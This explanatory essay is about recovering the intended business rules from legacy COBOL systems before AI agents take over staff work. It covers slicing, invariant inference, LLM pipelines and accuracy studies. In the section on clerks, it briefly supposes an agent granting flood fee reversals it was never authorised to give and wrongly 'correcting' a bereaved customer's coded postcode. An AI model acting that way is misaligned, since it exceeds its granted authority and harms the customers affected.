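# Recovering intended rules from institutional code before handing the work to AI agents

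## Legacy code, business rules and the specification an agent needs

Legacy code is old software that an institution still uses. Its documentation is often poor, and the people who maintain it are usually not the people who wrote it. Banks, insurers, tax offices and benefit agencies depend on such code, much of it in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. The code works out who owes money, who qualifies for a payment and how large the payment should be. In many institutions it is also the only complete statement of the rules for these decisions, either because nobody wrote them down elsewhere or because the written rules and the code have since diverged.

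This becomes a practical problem when an institution wants to hand the work to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision. Somebody has to tell the agent which rules to follow. The usual method is to extract them from the old code, but the code may not be a reliable source.

### The scale of legacy systems

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies for the legacy systems that most needed modernizing for its report *Information Technology* (2025). It scored the 69 systems they named and singled out 11. These were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight of them used outdated programming languages. Both of the Treasury's systems on the list run on COBOL and assembly language, and fewer and fewer people have the skills to support either. These are the worst cases,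 so they overstate the typical age. The federal government as a whole spends more than $100 billion a year on IT and cybersecurity, and agencies typically report that about 80% of it goes on running and maintaining what they already have. Replacement is slow. GAO drew up a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernizing three.

The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays US retirement and disability benefits, is one of the larger cases of legacy code. *Social Security Administration's Software Modernization and Use of Common Business Oriented Language* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2012) reports that the agency had over 60 million lines of COBOL as of June 2010. By late 2011, about 439 of its applications contained the language. The contractor Lockheed Martin estimated in 2005 that redeveloping them in another language would take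 10 to 15 years. In October 2017, the agency began a five-year plan to replace its core systems, and it was drafting the next plan by the time *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2024) was published.

In March 2025, news outlets reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, planned to rewrite the code within months. Experts worried that rushing the work would cause technical problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration’s software* (2025), which relays a story from Wired. The article still gives the size as more than 60 million lines, so either the total had barely changed in 15 years or nobody had recounted it.

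France has a comparable system at the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the national family benefits agency. *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code* (Merigoux, 2022), a slide deck from the French computer science institute Inria, includes a table of French tax and benefit software that lists 6.9 million lines of COBOL at CNAF for "various benefits". The largest income tax program in the table has 100,000 lines. Merigoux gives no date or method for the CNAF count, so it is safest to treat it as an order of magnitude.

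Line counts are also a poor guide to how many rules a system contains. Merigoux and colleagues wrote their own version of the French housing benefit in Catala, a programming language for legal rules, and 106 pages of legal text became about 7,000 lines of code. The comparison is rough because it covers one benefit in a purpose-built language, but it suggests that the rules are a small part of the 6.9 million lines and that most of the rest handles files, screens and payments.

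CNAF's director, Nicolas Grivel, told a parliamentary inquiry in January 2026 that the agency pays more than €100 billion a year to 13 million claimants (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 13*, 2026). CNAF's *Schéma directeur du système d’information 2023* (2023) describes its core application, Cristal, as old but reliable. The agency had intended to move benefits out of Cristal one at a time, starting with housing. Once the housing benefit was running on the new system, CNAF concluded that it could not sustain this approach, because the benefits depend on one another in their calculation. Cristal therefore stays in service through 2027, and CNAF now envisages retiring it under the plan for 2027–2031. Any single rule in a system like this is likely to depend on others, which makes it hard to extract on its own.

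### How the code becomes the only full record

A program has to produce some result for every case it processes, including cases that a manual can leave open. Where the law or policy didn't settle a case, a programmer had to choose the result, and the code is often the only record of that choice.

Merigoux's housing benefit project turned up two errors in the written rules. The executive order behind the benefit lacked a table of parameters, and in one place it gave €459 instead of €59.47. The government fixed both in a new order of 29 July 2022. Until then, a reader could not have computed the benefit correctly from the order, yet CNAF was paying it every month. The agency's software presumably contained the working values.

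The SSA told its auditors that it had kept adding business rules over the years, leaving it with increasingly complex systems and limited documentation. For one application, the auditors found that key staff carried the knowledge informally, which would put operations at risk if they left. The agency did not accept that it faced a shortage of COBOL programmers, and it listed its safeguards against losing what they knew. These included "COBOL's self-documenting nature" and the comments inside the code, so the agency was relying partly on the program itself to preserve the rules.

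Even where the law exists in full, checking the code against it is hard. Merigoux points out that one article of law can correspond to several rules scattered across a program. Laws also tend to state a base case and then its exceptions, a structure most programming languages lack. The people who check the software for legal correctness work from test cases and never discuss the code. Test cases cover standard situations well, but it is hard to cover every exception with them.

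In *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the problem in similar terms, as "institutional knowledge that now exists only in the code itself". Anthropic sells a tool for this work and has a reason to stress the difficulty. In a reply to that post, *Claude Code and COBOL modernization*, the consultancy Thoughtworks notes that COBOL's designers meant it to be readable, and attributes the difficulty to how much someone has to take in. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can understand every line of a program and still not know why a line is there.

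### Business rules, rule mining and specifications

A business rule states what an institution does or requires under given conditions, such as when it charges a fee. Business rule mining extracts these rules from existing software and restates them so that people can check and change them. It involves a good deal of sorting, because some code, such as a line that opens a file or reformats a date, expresses no business rule.

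A specification is an explicit, inspectable description of how a system or an agent *should* behave. A mined rule describes what a program does, so it belongs in a specification only once someone with the authority to do so has accepted it as correct.

An invented program shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a utility company, also invented, runs a few lines of COBOL every night to set late fees:

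```
IF DAYS-LATE > 30 AND ACCOUNT-TYPE NOT = "S"
    COMPUTE FEE = BALANCE * 0.015
ELSE
    MOVE 0 TO FEE
END-IF.
IF POSTCODE = "99999"
    MOVE 0 TO FEE
END-IF.
```

The program charges a fee of 1.5% of the balance, or $30 on $2,000, when an account is more than 30 days late. The company's manual applies the fee "from the 30th day", so an account that is exactly 30 days late owes the fee under the manual but not under the program.

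Accounts of type S never pay, and nobody at the company remembers why.

When a customer has been bereaved, clerks enter 99999 in the postcode field to remove the fee. No document mentions this practice, and the line of code behind it looks like a leftover from testing, and may have begun as one.

Finally, after floods, supervisors reverse the fees for affected customers by hand, without recording a reason. The program contains nothing about floods.

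### Why a clerk could manage without a specification

The company never needed a full specification, because the program did the arithmetic and a clerk at the terminal supplied the judgment it lacked. The clerk knew which customers had just been widowed, had learned from a colleague what to type, and could ask a supervisor when a case looked wrong.

Suppose an agent replaces the clerk and works from rules extracted accurately from the code. Those rules include a zero fee for postcode 99999 but no reason to enter that postcode. If the agent is also told to keep addresses accurate, it may well replace a widow's 99999 with her real postcode, and the next nightly run will charge her a late fee. No error message will appear, and the fee calculation will still match the old program exactly.

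A model's own judgment can make up for missing rules in only some cases. A capable agent that finds a note about a death might guess what 99999 is for, or propose waiving the fee without a rule that says to. But general good sense won't tell it what type S accounts are or how much discretion the company allows. Supervisors may have the authority to reverse fees after a flood, but an agent that starts doing the same is using a power nobody gave it. An agent that misunderstands a rule can also repeat the mistake on every account in a single night, whereas a clerk's mistake affects only the customers at one desk.

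Institutions also rely on people to check and correct what their software produces. Grivel told the inquiry that CNAF pays all its claimants on the fifth of the month, then checks the payments and corrects them where necessary. For benefits that depended on quarterly declarations of income, Grivel estimated that 60% of the declarations contained at least one error. Since March 2025 the agency has filled in the declarations for two of the main benefits in advance, and 96% of claimants confirm them unchanged. The errors Grivel described show that what an agency ends up paying can differ from what its software first calculated, but they are not evidence of bad code, because they were in the claimants' data rather than the program's rules.

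### Implemented, intended and practised behaviour

Three descriptions of the same system are therefore in play, and they can all differ:

- **Implemented behaviour** is what the code does when it runs.
- **Intended behaviour** is what the people with authority over the system meant, or now mean, it to do.
- **Practised behaviour** is what the institution does once one counts the corrections, overrides and workarounds of its staff. A workaround is a use of the system against its design to get a result that it does not offer.

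For the late-fee program they come apart as follows.

| Case | Implemented | Intended | Practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account exactly 30 days late | No fee | A fee, if the manual is right | No fee |
| Account type S | No fee | Unknown | No fee |
| Bereaved customer | A fee, unless the postcode is 99999 | Probably no fee, though nobody has written it down | Clerks enter 99999, so no fee |
| Customer in a flooded area | A fee | Unknown, perhaps relief | Supervisors reverse the fee by hand |

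An agent's specification needs the middle column, which is also the one with gaps. Anyone with access can run the code and watch what it does. Practised behaviour leaves traces, such as odd postcodes and reversed charges, even if the reasons are missing. Intentions are on record only if somebody wrote them down, and that record may be out of date or wrong, like the French order with its €459.

Intentions can also change over time. Suppose type S once stood for the company's own staff, and the company abolished staff discounts years ago. The exemption would then be what its designers wanted but the opposite of what the present management wants. "Meant, or now mean" covers both intentions, so somebody has to choose between them in a case like this.

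The central question is how much intended behaviour, if any, can be recovered from implemented and practised behaviour. The answer may differ between lines of a program, since the 30-day threshold has two records to compare and type S has only the code.

### How companies approach such projects in late 2026

Most published guidance covers replacing old software with new, which is a narrower job than handing an agent the work that staff do using that software, but the methods have a lot in common. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a tool that extracts structured business rules from COBOL and related mainframe code, and a coding agent then builds new services from those rules. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) starts with a single pilot process. Codex, the company's coding agent, documents what the old programs do, drafts a design and a specification for the replacement,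 and writes the tests. Engineers confirm which jobs run in production and supply what Codex cannot infer from code, such as the operational context and who owns what.

The tests in these projects are mostly parity tests, which pass when the new system gives the same output as the old one. In a mid-2026 guide to its own migrations, Anthropic explicitly recommends using the old code as the specification and tells readers that "your original codebase is the ground truth either way".

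One developer used Claude to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into a new language. The agents produced a million lines in less than two weeks, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Bun's existing test suite passed in full before the merge, but 19 faults surfaced afterwards and have since been fixed. Another developer moved an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. That project compared the old and new versions on seven realistic scenarios and treated any change in behaviour as a bug.

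*Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents*, from the French company Mistral, describes a project closer to the institutional case, the translation into C++ of 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 that simulate underground reservoirs for a European energy operator. The program had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments. Mistral first built a way to check that the two versions gave equal numbers, both at the end and at intermediate points that the client's engineers had chosen. It also used more than a hundred agents to document the code. Agents then translated the program fully autonomously for a week, and the result worked but read like Fortran in C++ syntax. Mistral settled on having a human operator supervise the agents module by module.

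These are vendors' accounts of their own successes, and they come from settings where there was little doubt about what the code was meant to do. The developer who moved Bun had created it, and a simulator can be checked against physics. Nobody can establish the intent of the type S exemption in either of these ways.

A new late-fee program with a perfect parity score would keep the missing fee on day 30, the type S exemption and the fee for flooded customers. That may do little harm while the staff remain, because clerks can type 99999 into the new system as they did into the old one. If an agent takes over the clerks' work too, flooded customers stop getting relief, and the parity tests would not detect the change.

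Some organisations have objected to direct translation on broader grounds. The SSA told its auditors that it avoided direct conversions of COBOL because they would carry over the original's inefficiencies. It had also found that redeveloping the application that assigns Social Security numbers would help it comply better with policy. Thoughtworks also argues that direct translation reproduces a system's weaknesses in another language. Its own process includes deciding what to retain, drop or change, and it warns that much of what shapes those priorities is in stakeholders' heads. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Code can help streamline cost prohibitive COBOL modernization* reports a different objection from IBM, a major supplier of mainframes. Responding to Anthropic's post, IBM argued that moving code does not reproduce decades of integration between hardware and software.

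In Anthropic's COBOL post, the client's engineers decide whether the tests are sufficient and which business scenarios subject-matter experts need to check. More recent advice is largely about pace. Quakenbush's *How to choose the next safe step in application modernization* (2026), written for GitHub, recommends assessing the old application and then taking one bounded step. According to Anthropic's *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects*, agents can now finish such a project in months, and change management determines the pace.

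## How business rules are extracted from code

Rule miners work from a program's source code, records of its runs, or both. In recent systems, a language model usually writes up the rules, but most still begin with older extraction methods.

The late-fee program appears again below, with line numbers and some housekeeping that a real program would need. It now reads an account from a file, saves the result and counts the accounts it has processed.

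```
 1  READ ACCOUNT-FILE AT END GO TO FINISH.
 2  IF DAYS-LATE > 30 AND ACCOUNT-TYPE NOT = "S"
 3      COMPUTE FEE = BALANCE * 0.015
 4  ELSE
 5      MOVE 0 TO FEE
 6  END-IF.
 7  IF POSTCODE = "99999"
 8      MOVE 0 TO FEE
 9  END-IF.
10  REWRITE ACCOUNT-RECORD.
11  ADD 1 TO RECORDS-DONE.
```

### Static analysis and slicing

Static analysis means studying a program's text without running it. The tool first parses the text, using COBOL's grammar to break each statement into parts and arrange them in a tree. In that tree, line 3 is a computation with FEE as its target and BALANCE as one of its sources.

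Next the tool builds a control-flow graph, which shows which statement can run after which. Line 2 leads to line 3 if its condition is true and to line 5 if it is false. Lines 3 and 5 both lead to line 7, which leads either to line 8 or straight to line 10. A data-flow graph then shows where each value comes from. The fee that line 10 saves may come from line 3, 5 or 8, and line 3 uses the balance from line 1.

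A large program can have thousands of variables, most of which don't matter to the business. Cosentino, Cabot and colleagues (2013), in *Extracting Business Rules from COBOL*, offer three heuristics for finding the ones that do. A variable is a good candidate if a calculation changes it, or if it appears in a condition or in a statement that displays or requests data. In the late-fee program, these heuristics pick out FEE, DAYS-LATE, ACCOUNT-TYPE and POSTCODE. They also pick out RECORDS-DONE, because line 11 does arithmetic on it, and a person would have to remove it. BALANCE meets none of the three, but the next step recovers it.

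One step in extracting business rules from code is slicing. A backward slice is the set of all statements that may affect a chosen variable at a chosen point in the program. *Dependency-Based Extraction of Conditional Statements for Understanding Business Rules* (Hatano, Ishio and colleagues, 2016) defines the two kinds of dependency that slicing follows backwards from that point. A statement is data-dependent on another if it may use a value that the other sets, and control-dependent if the other determines whether it runs.

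Starting from the fee in line 10, data dependence leads to lines 3, 5 and 8, and from line 3 back to line 1. Control dependence adds lines 2 and 7. Line 11 drops out, because the count of accounts has no effect on any fee. The tool then follows each path through the slice and collects the conditions along it, which gives three rules:

| Rule | Condition | Effect | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LF-1 | More than 30 days late, type not S, postcode not 99999 | Fee is 1.5% of the balance | 2, 3, 7 |
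| LF-2 | 30 days late or less, or type S | No fee | 2, 5 |
| LF-3 | Postcode 99999 | No fee, whatever the other fields contain | 7, 8 |

These rules describe the program exactly, so they also reproduce its disagreement with the manual about day 30.

The slice contains one more condition, the end-of-file check in line 1. It determines whether any of the later lines run, so taken literally, every rule should begin "if there is another account in the file". Four COBOL experts at IBM reviewed the rules that Cosentino and colleagues had extracted from an application for managing flights and pilots. Their only concern was that some rules still contained technical conditions like this one.

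As a remedy for Java programs, Hatano and colleagues proposed keeping only the paths that end in the output of interest. On those paths the end-of-file check always has the same result, so it no longer counts as a condition. The postcode check still counts, because the fee that reaches line 10 depends on it. In an attendance-management system, their method left developers with 4,381 conditions to examine across all outputs, compared with 7,527 for ordinary slicing.

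Slicing has been at the core of rule mining for 30 years. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (1996), in *Business rule extraction from legacy code*, combined it with a way of classifying variables and tried the result on industrial programs. According to Cosentino and colleagues, the 1996 method could present a rule as code, as a formula, or as a chain of inputs and outputs. As a formula, the late fee is:

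```
FEE = 0.015 × BALANCE   if DAYS-LATE > 30, ACCOUNT-TYPE ≠ "S"
                        and POSTCODE ≠ "99999"
FEE = 0                 otherwise
```

The formula is equivalent to the table and easier to read, but its "otherwise" covers punctual customers, type S accounts and postcode 99999 together. A reader of the code might notice that the postcode check stands apart from the rest, as if somebody had added it later, but the formula doesn't show this separation.

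The 2013 framework added a vocabulary that replaces variable names with labels a business reader can follow. For instance, MAX-CAP becomes "maximum capacity". Somebody has to supply these labels if the system doesn't already hold them. They would not help much with the type S exemption, because nobody at the utility can explain the letter S, which is a value rather than a variable name.

COBREX, a later open-source tool from the Indian research group RISHA Lab, follows much the same steps. It parses the program, builds the control-flow graph, and gathers every statement that involves a given business variable, together with the conditions around it. If the late-fee program also cancelled the reminder letter whenever it waived a fee, COBREX would list the waiver and the cancellation separately, because it handles one variable at a time. *A-COBREX* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents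 a successor that finds rules spanning several variables. Language models have also begun to do the slicing. In *SLICEMATE* (2025), one agent proposes a slice, another verifies it and a third completes it.

Static analysis covers every branch of a program, including branches that haven't run in years. Its main weakness is that some rules lie outside the code it analyses. If the utility kept the 1.5% in a database table, static analysis would extract LF-1 as "balance times RATE", and analysts would have to find the number elsewhere. Agrawal, Das and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *From Code to Requirements*. Their system relies mainly on static analysis, so it under-represents or misses behaviour determined at run time, as well as rules in database procedures and message routing.

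### Inference from runs

A second approach is to observe the program as it runs and look for invariants, which are conditions that always hold at a given point, such as the start or end of a procedure. The best-known tool is Daikon, described in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007). Daikon records the values of variables each time a procedure starts or finishes. It then tests those values against 75 kinds of condition, for example that a number stays within certain bounds or is a fixed multiple of another, and discards any condition that has a counterexample. It reports only the remaining conditions that it estimates are unlikely to have arisen by chance.

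Suppose Daikon monitors the late-fee program for a month and separately analyzes the accounts that were charged a fee. It should correctly find that the fee is always 0.015 times the balance. If one of those accounts was 31 days late, it may also find, again correctly, that DAYS-LATE is never below 31.

Suppose the company cuts off households once they owe $4,000, so many late households owe exactly that, and the month's records happen to include no business customers. Daikon would report that the fee never exceeds $60. An analyst might write this up as "late fees are capped at $60", which sounds plausible for a utility. But the program contains no cap, and it would charge $150 to a business that owed $10,000. The false rule comes from the company's practice of cutting off supply, which is nowhere in the code.

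Ernst and colleagues give a real example of the same error. They ran Daikon on a stack, a simple structure for storing items, and it reported that no item on the stack was null, meaning empty. The stack's code doesn't require this. Daikon reported it because the tests never put a null item on the stack.

Daikon's check for chance can filter out patterns that rest on a few observations, but the $60 cap might rest on data from hundreds of households. More data of the same kind wouldn't help either. *ClassInvGen* (2025) reports false conditions from Daikon that survived a second set of tests because both sets happened to build similar data.

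Daikon can also make the opposite error and discard a rule that holds for nearly every customer. It can read spreadsheets as well as program runs, so the utility could give it the month-end account records, after supervisors have reversed the fees of flooded customers. One such account contradicts LF-1, so Daikon would discard the rule. A method that drops a condition after one counterexample is poorly suited to an institution with unrecorded exceptions.

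Daikon can only find the kinds of conditions on its list. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces the list with a language model. The paper's tool, Oca, gives the model the source code of a Java program and asks for up to five conditions at each point. It inserts these into the program, runs the existing tests, and reports every condition that ran at least once and never failed. On average, 28% of the surviving conditions use a function from the program itself, which Daikon's list doesn't allow. In the late-fee case, this would permit a condition such as "if the account is exempt, the fee is zero", provided the program had its own function for deciding who is exempt. Oca produced fewer false conditions than Daikon in a manual check, but it still accepts any condition the tests don't contradict.

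Unlike the code's text, records of its runs can provide evidence of use. If they show that line 8 removes thirty fees a month, somebody is relying on that line.

### Language-model pipelines

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it the code and ask for the rules. *LLM Vs Rule-Based* (Chiranjeevi and Chimalakonda, 2025) presents COBRAIN, a tool that does this with a few worked examples in the prompt. In a study with 28 participants, over 80% found COBRAIN's rules easier to understand than COBREX's.

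Systems for larger bodies of code tend to parse the code first and then use a language model. One reason is that models have been trained on little COBOL. According to *CoSTAR* (2026), it makes up 0.0186% of the programming-language tokens in The Stack v3, a public collection of code, because most COBOL in production is confidential. Another reason is the size of the code. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a model processing an entire business component at once fills the gaps with plausible inventions. Kalohia (2026), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I*, reports that informal trials without a parser produced more invented content, cost more and covered the code's structure less well.

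Kalohia's pipeline, tried on about 3.4 million lines of code from a financial institution, is typical of the current approach. A parser works out which programs call each other, which database tables they use and how data moves between fields. The model receives these facts along with the raw code. Rajbhoj, Somase and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM for software modernization*, also split each program into paragraphs, the named blocks that make up a COBOL program, because a whole program might not fit into the model's input. They add a dictionary that translates abbreviations in the code into business terms.

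The model then writes each rule in a fixed format. Agrawal and colleagues require an actor, a condition and an outcome. The tool in Google Cloud's *Extract business rules* uses Gherkin, a plain-text format for describing scenarios, in which LF-3 might look like this:

```
Given an account with postcode 99999
When the nightly run sets the late fee
Then the fee is 0
```

The actor here is the nightly run. The clerk who typed 99999 does not appear, because nothing in the program refers to a clerk.

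Each rule also links to the lines of code it came from, so a reviewer can go from LF-3 to lines 7 and 8. The links also allow some automatic checks, such as the one in Kalohia's pipeline, which confirms that every program and field mentioned in a rule exists in the parsed code. This check would catch the condition "if the customer is marked as deceased", since the program has no such field. It would miss "30 days late or more" in place of "more than 30 days late", because all the names are right. Comparing the faulty rule with the company's manual would also miss the error, because the two agree.

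Rajbhoj and colleagues use a second prompt to check the answer to the first, which might catch this kind of error. The output is still hard to check. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) points out that a model can write a fluent summary that completely misreads the business logic, and that the usual ways of scoring a summary need a reference text, which legacy COBOL doesn't have.

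A rule that the model left out is harder to notice than one it got wrong. *AgenTest* (2026) describes a check for omissions, although it works with the written instructions of AI agents rather than COBOL. Each extracted rule must quote the passage that supports it. The system then returns to every passage that no rule has quoted and asks the model whether it contains a missing rule. In the late-fee program, this check would flag lines 7 to 9 if the model had dismissed them as test code.

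Some pipelines draw on documents and tests as well as code, and these can conflict. The seven agents in Agrawal and colleagues' system settle many conflicts by a fixed order of precedence, in which tests outrank documentation. Suppose the utility has an old test that expects no fee on day 30, contrary to the manual. The system would follow the test and log the decision. But the test probably records what the program did when somebody wrote the test, so it isn't independent evidence that the manual is wrong. Only conflicts that call for a business judgment go to a person, which helps explain how the system extracted 1,612 rules from 14 services in an average of under nine minutes per service.

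Human review comes last. Analysts using Kalohia's pipeline accept or edit each item, and Kalohia describes recovered rules as "review candidates, not approved policies".

### The behavioral specification graph

*AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) puts the extracted rules into a behavioral specification graph, which, unlike a list, shows the order in which the rules apply and what each step needs from the one before. One agent extracts the rules, a second builds the graph, a third writes new code from it and a fourth tests that code. The graph is built before the new code so that people can inspect the extracted logic first.

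Formally, the graph G has five parts, written (V, E, Pre, Post, Inv). Its edges have a direction and never form a loop, which makes it a directed acyclic graph. The parts are as follows:

- V contains the operations, each a distinct piece of business such as "validate order".
- E ⊆ V × V × L is a set of edges that show the flow of control. Each edge has one label from L = {sequence, conditional, parallel, error}.
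- Pre assigns to each operation its preconditions, which must hold before it runs.
- Post assigns to each operation its postconditions, which must hold after it has run.
- Inv is a set of invariants that must hold throughout the whole workflow.

A *sequence* edge means that the second operation always follows the first. A *conditional* edge has a guard, which the graph stores as a precondition of the operation the edge leads to. Operations joined by a *parallel* edge can run at the same time, and an *error* edge applies when something fails. Each operation also lists its inputs, its outputs, the rules it implements and its behaviour on error. If an output of one operation is an input of another, the second depends on the first, so data dependence needs no separate edges.

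The late-fee operation could be written like this:

```
operation       set-late-fee
inputs          DAYS-LATE (whole number), ACCOUNT-TYPE (letter),
                BALANCE (dollars), POSTCODE (text)
outputs         FEE (dollars)
Pre             the run has read an account, not the end of the file
Post            if DAYS-LATE > 30 and ACCOUNT-TYPE ≠ "S"
                   and POSTCODE ≠ "99999", then FEE = 0.015 × BALANCE
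                if DAYS-LATE ≤ 30 or ACCOUNT-TYPE = "S", then FEE = 0
                if POSTCODE = "99999", then FEE = 0
rules           LF-1, LF-2, LF-3
error_behavior  none in the code
edge in         (read-account, set-late-fee, conditional)
edge out        (set-late-fee, save-account, sequence)
```

The end-of-file check, which was unwanted in the slice, is now the guard on the incoming edge. An invariant for the whole graph might be that the nightly run never changes an account's type. Because the graph is acyclic, it cannot contain the loop that moves the program from one account to the next, so it describes how the program handles a single account.

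The format is most useful for rules that are only implicit in the code. Ahmed and Galib give the example of a telecoms program that normally blocks orders on suspended accounts but allows orders to disconnect the service. This exemption isn't labelled in the code, and a line-by-line translation could easily lose it. The graph includes it as an explicit entry that a reviewer can see.

It is less clear that an agent pipeline needs the graph to produce working code. With the stronger models Ahmed and Galib tried, a single prompt produced better new code on average than the full pipeline, but it gave them nothing to inspect along the way. Their test programs were also short, around 200 to 300 lines each, and they expect real systems to need graphs nested inside graphs.

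### Conditions without reasons

For the late-fee program, any of these methods produces a set of conditions and effects with links to the code. The set doesn't include flood relief, because supervisors grant it by hand. BRCommunity's *Business Rules Discovery from Existing Applications* warns of this kind of gap and advises reconciling the rules found in software with those from documents and people.

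The reasons for rules are usually missing too. The specification graph has a place for what must be true before and after an operation, but none for why the institution wants it that way. Google's tool has a "Justification" field, but it explains how the tool derived the rule and why the rule is probably accurate. Ahmed and Galib attach a confidence score to each rule, which reflects how clearly the tool could extract it. LF-3 would presumably score high because its code is very plain, but the score wouldn't explain what 99999 is for.

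When code contains the reason for a rule, it is most likely to be in a comment, and some pipelines delete comments. Rajbhoj and colleagues remove them before extraction because comments can be out of date and may identify the programmers who wrote them. These concerns are sensible, but if line 7 had once carried the comment "bereaved customers, per J. Miller, 1994", deleting it would have removed the only written explanation of the rule.

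A language model can also invent a reason that isn't in the code. Kalohia says that the model's summaries cover the "what and why" of a program. For type S, a model might well write that staff accounts are exempt, since "staff" starts with S and such exemptions are common enough among utilities. The link beside that sentence would take a reviewer to line 2, which contains the exemption but doesn't mention staff.

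## How accurate the extracted rules are

An extraction can include rules that are false, and it can leave out rules that are real. Precision is the share of the extracted rules that are correct. Recall is the share of the real rules that the extraction found. Evaluations often combine the two into a single figure, the F1 score:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Suppose a tool correctly extracts LF-1 and LF-2 from the late-fee program but omits LF-3, which waives the fee for postcode 99999. Its precision is 100%, its recall is 67% and its F1 score is 0.80. A reader can't tell from the F1 score that the missing rule is the one bereaved customers depend on.

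Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a reviewer can check each extracted rule against the code. Measuring recall requires a gold standard, a list of all the real rules, which experts usually compile by reading the same code.

### The main evaluations

Specification-mining tools that predate language models had a mixed record. In *A Comparative Study of Programmer-Written and Automatically Inferred Contracts*, Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (2009) ran one such tool, Daikon, on 25 classes whose programmers had written conditions that the code should meet. Daikon found about 60% of those conditions. It also found many valid ones that the programmers had left out, but about a third of its output was wrong or irrelevant.

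In *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016), Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues tested rules about the correct use of Java's standard libraries. They inspected alarms raised when a program appeared to break a rule, and found that about 98% were false for rules mined by a tool and about 83% for rules written by people. These rules concern programming practice rather than fees or benefits, so the results are a poor guide to how well today's tools extract business rules.

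Four more recent evaluations deal with business rules in COBOL and similar code. One is by Swimm, which sells its own extraction tool and tested a competitor's.

| Evaluation | Code | Extractor | Scored against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Vs Rule-Based* | COBOL programs | COBRAIN (language model) and COBREX (static analysis) | A hand-made list of rules | F1 of 0.73 for COBRAIN, 0.59 for COBREX |
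| Kalohia | 158 of a financial institution's 881 programs | A parser and an OpenAI model | 984 rules from mainframe experts | Precision 93%, no figure for recall |
| Ahmed and Galib | 8 invented programs of 195 to 310 lines | GPT-4o-mini | 106 rules, drafted by GPT-4o and edited by one person | Precision 90.2%, recall 92.3% |
| Swimm | 2 Medicare programs of 4,692 and 18,835 lines | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | Swimm's own audit | Faults in up to 38 of 280 rules, and many rules missing |

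COBRAIN's score of 0.73 could mean a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.59, or the reverse. In the first case, nearly all the rules it extracted would be correct, but it would miss many others. In the second, it would find nearly all the rules, but much of its output would be wrong. *LLM Vs Rule-Based* does report precision and recall separately for a comparison with COBREX's output, in which COBRAIN had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.746. But COBREX scored only 0.59 against the hand-made list, so agreement with it is weak evidence that COBRAIN's rules are correct.

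### Wrong rules

Kalohia's *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements* covers by far the most code, about 3.4 million lines. Subject-matter experts helped choose the 158 programs so that they included the main program types and some very complex ones. Two experts then judged a sample of the rules the tool extracted, with a third reviewer to settle disagreements, and they accepted 93%. Kalohia doesn't report the sample size or how often the experts disagreed.

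Kalohia also counted errors across the whole portfolio, both for analysts working by hand and for the tool. The counts for the four types of code add up to 5,492 errors by hand and 5,950 with the tool, which is 8% more. The tool made slightly more errors on every type.

Kalohia divides these errors by lines of code, which gives the tool an average error rate of 0.25%. This rate is misleadingly low because most lines contain no rule. The sampled programs had about six rules each. At that rate, all 881 programs would contain about 5,500 rules, which works out to roughly one error per rule. That figure isn't a fair error rate either, because the sample wasn't random and Kalohia doesn't define an error, so some errors may concern a file or a database table rather than a rule.

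Comparing the tool with analysts is still useful because analysts are the usual alternative. By Kalohia's figures, the tool cut the work from 10,886 hours to 3,320, saving more than 16 hours for each additional error. The manual hours may have been estimated rather than measured, because they work out to almost exactly 312.5 lines an hour for every type of code, or 2,500 lines in an eight-hour day.

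Ahmed and Galib report a precision of 90.2%, averaged over eight programs with equal weight. Of the 115 rules extracted across all eight, 98 were correct, or 85%. Most of the difference comes from an order-validation program, for which the tool listed 25 rules and the gold standard had 12. Ahmed and Galib regard the extra rules as plausible ones the annotator missed. If they are right, the low precision on this program reflects gaps in the gold standard more than mistakes by the tool.

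Swimm's test shows most clearly what wrong rules look like. Omer Rosenbaum, Swimm's chief technology officer, describes it again in *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* The two programs, whose code is public, calculated payments under Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people. Swimm removed the comments and ran Claude Code three times on each program, with about 800 words of instructions. It then audited 280 rules from the best run on the smaller program, which handles hospice claims.

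Twenty of the 280 rules had descriptions too vague to use, such as "Sum, move, zero". Seven were attached to the wrong part of the program or the wrong year, and eleven were missing a condition. If no rule had two faults, 38 were faulty, or about 14%.

All 11 rules lost the same condition, that a claim must include more than zero units of care. One of these rules applies to claims with 1 to 31 units and sets the payment rate at 98.19 times a local wage index, plus 44.72, which is $142.91 when the index is 1. Without the lost condition, a claim for no care would get the same rate.

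On the larger program, which handles outpatient claims, the run that produced the most rules also contained nine wrong dollar amounts. One threshold for 2017 appeared as $3,325 instead of $3,825. A reviewer would have to look up the original figure to notice the error.

Swimm gives its own tool 100% for both coverage and accuracy on the same programs and reports no independent check, so that score deserves little weight. The specific faults are more credible because anyone can compare them with the public code. Anthropic has since replaced the model that made those faults.

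### Missing rules

Kalohia lists recall among the study's measures but never gives a figure for it, so the 93% can't show how much of the institution's rulebook the tool recovered. Missing rules come first in the account of what went wrong, and the conclusion lists "occasional missed rules" among the tool's main limitations.

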